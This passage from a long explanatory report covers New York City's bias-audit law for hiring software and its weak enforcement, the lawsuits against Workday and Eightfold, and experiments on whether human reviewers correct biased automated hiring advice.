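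For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide large differences among the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but nine of the ten best scores belong to men. The published ratio of women's share to men's would be 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only the top ten would select women at one-ninth the rate of men.

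A tool can also have a good ratio and make bad decisions. One that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.0 in a large enough sample while rejecting many qualified people. A bias audit therefore can't provide an error rate or show that a particular rejection was wrong. It can reveal a pattern across many applicants, but only for sex, race and ethnicity, so it would have missed the age filter that the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup. The law probably didn't cover that filter, because the rule applies only to tools in which a computer works out at least some of the inputs or their weights, and a fixed age limit needs no such calculation.

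### Employers that published nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Among 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had done both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

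Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also included employers they had found in a pilot search for audits, which probably raised the share that complied. On the other hand, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

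About 95% of the 391 employers published no audit, but Wright and colleagues argue that outsiders can't know how many of them broke the law. They call this situation null compliance. An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't meet the three-part test for coverage. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. The share of covered employers that failed to publish a required audit would be zero if only the 18 that published one used a covered tool, but 94% if 300 employers did.

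The researchers wrote to the employers to check. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Each employer makes that judgment itself and doesn't have to register its tool or explain its reasoning, so the replies are hard to verify.

There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and did not respond when the researchers contacted it.

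Hiding a bad audit may cost an employer less than publishing it. Penalties reach $1,500 a day after the first violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the employer pays only if the city discovers the violation. Anyone considering a discrimination lawsuit, such as the one that rejected applicants brought against the hiring-software company Workday, can read a published audit with a low ratio, and a federal case can cost far more than the city's fines. Because the law requires publication but sets no minimum ratio, employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to break it.

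### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications. Not all of that software ranks or scores people, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

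In this larger sample, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can report many ratios. If ten audits each reported 20 ratios, and five of those audits had one low ratio each, half of the audits would contain a low ratio but only 2.5% of all the ratios would be low. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

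In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for well over half of their applicants. The audits leave these applicants out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to one group and calculated that group's lowest and highest possible ratios.

Applied to the earlier example, with 25 more applicants whose sex is unknown and the men's rate held at 0.5, their method gives these results:

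| Assumption about the 25 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as in a published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, and none advanced | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| All women, and all advanced | 65/125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

In the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this method. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. A published ratio just above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats groups similarly, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

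The city doesn't let auditors infer missing data on race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also report how many applicants with missing data advanced. If 12 of the 25 such applicants in the example advanced, the women's ratio could range only from about 0.71 to 0.93.

Some audits may also have little to do with the employer that publishes them. An audit can combine data from many companies that use the same tool, even if those companies use different cutoffs or hire for different jobs. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. Some auditors created the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios did not measure how the tool treats real people.

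### Why so few people complain

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. By September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, it had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The New York State Comptroller later audited the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025 and found that it had received very few complaints (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

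This isn't surprising, because the department asks for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants would usually learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so those who never received one may not know there is anything to report. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, because the city can fine the employer or ask a court to make it comply, but the law doesn't entitle them to a new decision or compensation.

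People who did try to complain could easily fail. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one call, the operator told the caller to take her complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and produced 20% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so it stands to benefit from stricter enforcement.

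The Comptroller published the findings in December 2025 and called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. No court or tribunal appears to have ruled on these, so some may not be violations. The department hadn't followed its own formal review procedure or asked the city's technology office for help, which may explain why it found so few problems.

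The 32 companies were also a poor sample for finding the most serious violations. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published an audit, and the department took the companies from those lists. An employer that used a covered tool and published nothing could not be on them.

### The city's response to the Comptroller

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better training and tracking, and more technical help from the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

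Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to do three things:

- research why it receives so few complaints;
- create a process for finding violations that nobody has reported;
- fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found, though it might review some of them.

The department is right that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. But its lack of evidence of violations is not reassuring, because most of the test complaints never reached it and it doesn't plan to look for violations on its own. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office concluded that the department can act without a complaint but rarely does.

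Even with limited staff, the department could ask 100 randomly chosen large employers what hiring software they use and how much weight they give its output. Some might refuse or give misleading answers, but the rest would provide a first estimate of how many employers the law covers.

### Employers that stopped using the tools

The law may have changed some employers' behaviour without any complaints. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service some employers had given up AI in hiring because of the law. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said many clients had contacted it with concerns after the law took effect.

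Unlike an appeal right, this prevents automated rejections instead of correcting them, and applicants benefit without having to notice anything. However, one company and one lawyer's clients are too few to show how common the practice is. Other employers may have kept their software and lowered its official weight enough to escape the three-part test. That would be a real change only if recruiters started to exercise more judgment instead of continuing to follow the score.

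It is also unclear whether applicants are better off when an employer abandons its tool. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without AI, particularly in private equity and investment banking, where firms have often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth. Employers that decide against using the software may have an interest in saying this, but human recruiters can discriminate too. The law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions, so nobody can compare them with the ratios for the tools.

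### Developments in 2026

The rules don't appear to have changed since the Comptroller's audit. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed only the 2023 rule and guidance. The New York City Council's main new measure on the subject, *Local Law 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It doesn't change private employers' duties.

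Enforcement could become stricter. Cunningham and Witt still described it as quiet in August 2026 but warned employers that this did not mean the risk was low. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has more money and staff. It is unclear whether hiring tools are among his priorities or whether the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144, but the extra resources weaken the department's main reason for waiting for complaints.

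Connecticut drew on New York City's law for its own rules, which take effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, they cover any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so employers would find it harder to avoid them by giving a tool's score the same weight as another factor. Employers must name the tool and disclose the sources of its data, but they don't need a bias audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

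## Rejected job applicants who sue Workday and Eightfold

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, disability or age over 40, but American employers have never had a general duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. The requirement that Connecticut's legislature dropped would therefore have been unusual. Few states or cities make employers disclose that software scored an application. As a result, most rejected applicants are given no reasons that they could dispute, and they have nobody to appeal to.

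Rejected applicants can sue if they suspect discrimination, but few do. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that experts attribute this to the complexity of such cases and to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. Some applicants are now suing the companies that make hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools discriminate. In a newer case against Eightfold, applicants argue that a hiring score is a kind of background report, which a 1970 law already lets people see and dispute.

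### Derek Mobley's allegations

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and he says he was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign that nobody had read the applications. They also argue that software could infer his race from his degree at Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023.

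A hundred rejections are suspicious, but Mobley can't tell from his own record whether software, recruiters or stronger competitors caused them. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied 100 times would expect seven or eight offers. But some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, and a weak candidate for one job may be weak for similar ones too.

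One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to favor people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess only job qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

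Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She allowed a claim of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

### Why a software vendor might be liable

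American discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday itself didn't employ or reject Mobley, so he had to argue that it belonged in one of these categories. In July 2024 Lin decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

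Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignores everyone above a cutoff, the employer chose the criterion, and the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable. Workday's software allegedly does more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others itself.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court partly wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the vendor could say that it doesn't hire anyone. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was worried about a similar gap.

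The agent theory also makes suing practical. If Mobley could sue only employers, he would need a separate case for each one, and a single rejection proves almost nothing. By suing the vendor, he can combine rejections from many employers and look for a pattern.

In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants who lived and sought jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. These rulings concern whether the allegations would break the law if true, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

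### The nationwide age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants about the age claim and invite them to join. They have to opt in because the case is a collective action, whereas a typical class action for damages includes people unless they opt out.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limited the collective to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and then either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. Judge Lin left the two sides to work out what counted as a recommendation. Anything below a "strong" match might not qualify.

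Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might sue. Lin replied that this estimate did not account for the limits in the definition, and that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She also held that applicants could seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would otherwise have got the job. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury to seek such an order, although it may not be enough for damages.

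The order is not evidence that Mobley is right, because at this early stage he needed only plausible allegations. More than 15,000 applicants joined by the March 7, 2026 deadline. If only a million people were eligible, about 1.5% of them joined, even though the case had received national publicity and applicants did not need to hire a lawyer to join.

### Where the Workday case stood in late 2026

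In January 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. By April both sides had finished arguing over whether an appeals court should settle the question immediately. The outcome is unclear, but the claim was still before Lin in November.

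The plaintiffs asked in September to bring a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- There is no evidence that Workday's AI scored or screened the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined.
- The disputed features came from two different companies, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.
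- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The age claim has a serious problem because, without the expert's missing age analysis, nobody can show that the tools put older people at a disadvantage. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages, but it is unclear whether the plaintiffs can still get that information.

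The comparison between employers is less convincing. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so they would report rejections whether or not a tool was involved. A better test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Evidence that the AI scored particular people is lacking partly because applicants never see their scores. The Amsterdam drivers had similar trouble proving that decisions about them were automated.

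Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person will have to sue alone, which few are likely to do. The government is also less likely to help than when the case began. The EEOC supported Mobley early on, but Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

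### The argument that a hiring score is a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another California hiring-software company, in January 2026. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice allege in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and uses information they never submitted, such as social media profiles and location data. They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person looks at their applications.

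The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), best known for letting people correct their credit reports, also covers reports that companies sell to employers. It defines a consumer report broadly, as information from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics", if an employer will use it to judge their eligibility for a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

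If Eightfold's scores meet these definitions, an employer that uses them would have to follow the same steps as for a criminal background check:

1. Before getting the report, the employer tells the applicant and obtains her written permission.
2. Before rejecting her because of the report, it sends her a copy and a summary of her rights.
3. It waits a reasonable time, so that she can respond.
4. If it then rejects her, it sends another notice that identifies the company behind the report and explains her right to dispute it.
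5. If she disputes the report, that company must reinvestigate for free, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

This would change hiring far more than a general notice on a careers page. If an employer rejected 980 of 1,000 applicants because of their scores, each of the 980 would receive their score, the vendor's name and a chance to object before the rejection became final, even if they hadn't suspected anything.

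The FCRA would still give applicants an incomplete right to contest decisions, because it lets people dispute the information in a report but doesn't require the employer to reconsider its decision. An applicant could correct a factual error in her profile, but it is less clear what she could do about a score of 2 based on correct facts, because a prediction about her future performance is hard to prove inaccurate. The act also lets reporting agencies withhold "risk scores" and "predictors" when people ask for their files, so she might need the employer's copy to see her score.

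The plaintiffs only have to prove that Eightfold failed to follow the required procedures, whereas Mobley has to prove that Workday's software is biased. According to the National Law Review, damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. A million applicants with one such violation each would bring the total to between $100 million and $1 billion, which would give vendors a strong reason to comply.

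### Eightfold's reply

Eightfold says it works with data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. It moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use. In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The case is now in federal court in California, and it is unclear whether the judge has ruled on the motion.

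Whether a vendor counts as a reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act depends largely on where its data comes from. A tool that only compares a CV with the job posting resembles software that the employer might have built for itself. If the tool adds an old online profile that the applicant never mentioned, the vendor is acting more like a background-check company. Eightfold's model also allegedly draws on the profiles of more than a billion people. If training a model on other people's data is enough to make a vendor a reporting agency, the act could cover much of the industry.

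The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the act, took roughly this broader view in 2024, writing that a company could qualify by collecting data to train an algorithm that scores workers. *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew that guidance in 2025. The plaintiffs will therefore have to rely mainly on the statute.

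TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs are using a decades-old law to settle a question that belongs to legislators. This is a reasonable objection to treating all scoring software as a reporting agency. It is weaker if Eightfold did gather outside information about applicants, because Congress passed the law to regulate companies that do that.

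### How disputes work for ordinary background checks

Employers have had to follow these steps for background checks for decades, but it is unclear whether the steps help applicants. There appear to be no published figures on how many applicants dispute a background check, how often the company corrects it, or how many of those applicants then get the job.

Even when everyone meets the deadlines, a correction may come too late for the applicant to get the job. An employer that waits a week before rejecting her may have filled the position by the time a 30-day reinvestigation ends, and the act doesn't require it to keep the position open. The corrected report would still be useful for her next application.

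Recent lawsuits allege that some employers don't leave even that much time. *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe* (Romero, 2026) reports that an applicant sued the outsourcing company TaskUs in November 2026 over a decision it had allegedly made before he knew it was coming. In July a worker brought a class action against HR-Revolution over a report that allegedly listed the same charges twice, and she says she had to leave the same day. No court has tested either account yet, and two lawsuits can't show how common such failures are. But if employers treat the waiting period as a formality, extending the act to AI scores would mostly give applicants information.

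### What a lawsuit can do that an appeal can't

For someone who needs a job, even a good lawsuit is a poor substitute for an appeal. An employer could recheck an application within days, while the job is still open. Mobley will have waited almost six years from his first complaint to the hearing on whether the case can continue as a group action, and *Bauserman*, the Michigan benefits case, took more than eight years to reach a final settlement. Applicants who join a group case also depend on lawyers they didn't choose. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the judge accused Mobley's lawyers of unreasonable delays, and that in January 2026 they were defending themselves and looking for other firms to help.

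But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence. Workday can see which customers have turned on its AI features and, with their consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Its contracts generally bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data, but they make an exception for court orders. A rejected applicant who wrote to an employer would have no right to this evidence. Such evidence was often associated with success in the lawsuits Stewart collected.

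A successful lawsuit could also affect many more people than an appeal to one employer, which would at best correct one application. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If the plaintiffs prove that a feature discriminates, Lin could order Workday to stop offering it in that form, which would protect applicants who never knew it had scored them. But the plaintiffs could settle for money and leave the software largely unchanged, and it is unclear whether Workday has changed any of its tools because of the case.

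Even a complete victory over Workday would help only people whom the tools disadvantaged because of a protected characteristic such as age or race. A 30-year-old whose CV the software misread for some other reason would have no claim. The Eightfold plaintiffs' theory would cover him, since it depends on how the vendor produced the score and whether he could check it.

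## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct automated hiring advice

An applicant who gets a mistake in her hiring score corrected still needs someone to reconsider the rejection. Most contestation rights end with a person reviewing the software's decision. In two large experiments, researchers gave people biased advice about applicants and recorded whether they corrected it. The participants were making a first decision, not responding to a rejected applicant's complaint, so the results apply to appeals only indirectly.

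### What automation bias is and how researchers measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, and so leave a wrong rejection in place. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore advice that is better than their own judgment. This can let a prejudiced recruiter overrule a fair recommendation.

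Some researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with the software, as in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions. But agreement alone doesn't show whether people catch errors. Suppose software makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer overturns five, agreeing with it 95% of the time. She may have fixed half the errors, or overturned five correct decisions and raised the number of errors to 15.

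A better method is to ask people questions with known answers and record their answers before and after they get advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants classify an aircraft, receive a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirm or change their answer. Hiring is harder to study this way because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

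### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, avoided this problem by using applicants whose performance it had already measured. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 528 people in Germany and Italy completed two tasks in February 2023. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay.

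The researchers trained software to predict how well people would do. That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The HR professionals hired people for the adding task and earned more if the people they chose solved more sums. The bankers lent money and earned more if borrowers repaid more. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

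The professionals worked under one of three conditions:

- 460 received no advice.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" model trained without gender or nationality.

Users of the generic model could see its bias. The researchers warned them that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for every characteristic, so a man could get two plus signs for being male.

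The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated both models as equally fair.

Even so, the advice changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans, although the bankers alone showed neither preference. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, under which Italians also did worse. In a longer report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) trace the gender reversal mainly to male professionals.

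The longer report also compares the people whom the HR professionals hired with those they would have hired by always following the advice:

| Advice | Average sums solved by the people they hired | Average if they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – |
| Generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals' own choices were no better than random ones. Following the generic model would have raised the average by about five sums, adding roughly €0.84 to earnings of about €6. Their pay therefore rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice, not for correcting it. A reviewer whose job is to find unfair rejections might behave differently. The models' advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on.

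Removing gender and nationality from the model reduced discrimination but did not end it, since German professionals still favoured Germans. It also lowered the hiring model's accuracy from 91% to about 85%. The generic model influenced people despite the warnings and visible grades. These may have helped, but the experiment cannot show whether they did, because nobody used the generic model without them.

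The biased model led the professionals to discriminate more, even though they rejected most recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which fairly describes how rarely they followed the advice but not how the model affected discrimination.

### The University of Washington's experiment

Participants in a later American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people online and analysed the choices of 528 of them. For each of four vacancies, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three men to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly less qualified, and the researchers discarded any decision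 that included him.

Participants got no advice for the first vacancy. For the others, they saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations to simulate an AI system, but based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

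Because participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, each decision left one of them out. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants picked both white candidates and left out a non-white one:

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
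| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderately biased advice, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the simulated AI did. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it somewhat but still went along with it in 85% to 91% of decisions.

This is strong evidence that people can pass on an AI's bias, but weaker evidence about whether they correct mistakes, because no single choice here was a mistake. When four candidates are equally good and one has to be rejected, it is reasonable to use the advice to break the tie. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, and each participant made four. A reviewer who handles appeals one at a time has the same difficulty seeing it.

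The lack of differences between candidates may also explain why these participants followed advice so much more often than the European professionals did. The professionals chose between applicants who differed in obvious ways, and had already told the researchers which characteristics they preferred. They also knew whether their model was discriminatory. The American participants heard only that the researchers wanted to compare AI recommendations with people's choices and see whether the advice made decisions more efficient.

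The main thing that seemed to help was an implicit association test, which here measured how quickly people linked racial groups with high or low status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among participants who took the test before choosing candidates. This result is tentative because, although choices were less stereotyped overall, none of the comparisons between particular groups was statistically significant. The overall effect also included decisions made without AI advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist the AI. Less stereotyped choices didn't always favour minorities either, as participants who took the test first were less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

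Participants who considered the advice unimportant were only partly protected from it. Severe bias changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. People may resist a bias they recognise but miss one they don't expect. That is a problem for appeals, because many software faults, such as Robodebt's income averaging, don't resemble a familiar prejudice.

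### Other reasons people accept bad advice

The American participants' own racial preferences don't explain why they followed biased advice. They showed no significant preference without advice, and they followed the advice whichever racial group it favored. Their scores on the association test didn't help predict their choices either.

The European evidence is mixed on whether people follow advice that suits them. The generic model influenced men more than women, which fits that idea. But the longer report is inconsistent about nationality, describing the shift against Italians as larger among Italian professionals in one place and among German professionals in another. Professionals' stated preferences also affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

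Time pressure may also have encouraged participants to rely on the advice. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pace of real CV screening. They gave no group more time, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also had little to gain from careful work, because they all earned a flat $8.65. The European professionals earned more for better choices but still chose no better than chance. The 13 who gave follow-up interviews tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A company reviewer who expects managers to dislike reversals may do the same.

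For appeals, the most important explanation is probably that the reviewers lacked information. The European professionals saw the same facts as the software and had no applicant to question, so they could weigh those facts differently but could not discover that one was false. They also never learned whether their choices had turned out well, so they could not tell when to distrust the advice. Several asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

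Choosing reviewers with more expertise may not stop automated recommendations from swaying them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares software that recommends an answer with software that helps people test their own hypotheses. Recommendations led people to say yes on less evidence, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts performed better than novices, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required by just as much.

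### Recruiters in Denmark and job centres in Poland

Recruiters in a real workplace did better. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months (Kaya works for Jobindex). They divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

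| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, where recruiters consulted the list | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after recruiters' own further searches | 0.88 |
| All contacted, where recruiters consulted the list | 0.85 |
| All contacted, where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

For the same vacancies, recruiters chose more evenly from the list than the software alone would have, even though the site hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The difference between vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and those where they skipped it is harder to interpret, because recruiters decided when to use it.

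Kaya and Bogers think closer attention made the choices fairer, because the ratio was higher among the candidates recruiters opened and those they contacted than among those they only viewed. Unlike participants in the two experiments, the recruiters could also look beyond the software's suggestions. But the ratio measures parity rather than the quality of decisions, and Jobindex doesn't know who got hired. Some of the gap between men and women may reflect differences in qualifications or in the jobs they wanted.

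Good AI can also make people less careful, which Dell'Acqua compared to "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

People who overrule software do not necessarily improve its decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test results, new hires did worse on average. In a field experiment described in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found that recruiters' own assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. If an appeal only gives a recruiter another look at the same CV, it may replace the software's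 error with the recruiter's.

Officials at Poland's job centres could overrule the software that sorted unemployed people into three categories from 2014 to 2019. The category determined what help each person could get. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the software used eight facts from registration and 15 more from a computer-based interview. It put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

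Officials reportedly changed the computer's category in fewer than 1% of cases. This figure is hard to verify, and like other agreement rates it doesn't show how many of the categories were wrong. It may also understate officials' influence. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that officials used their own judgment throughout the profiling process. One interview question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 predetermined answers. An official who disagreed with the likely result could perhaps have recorded a different answer instead of overriding the category.

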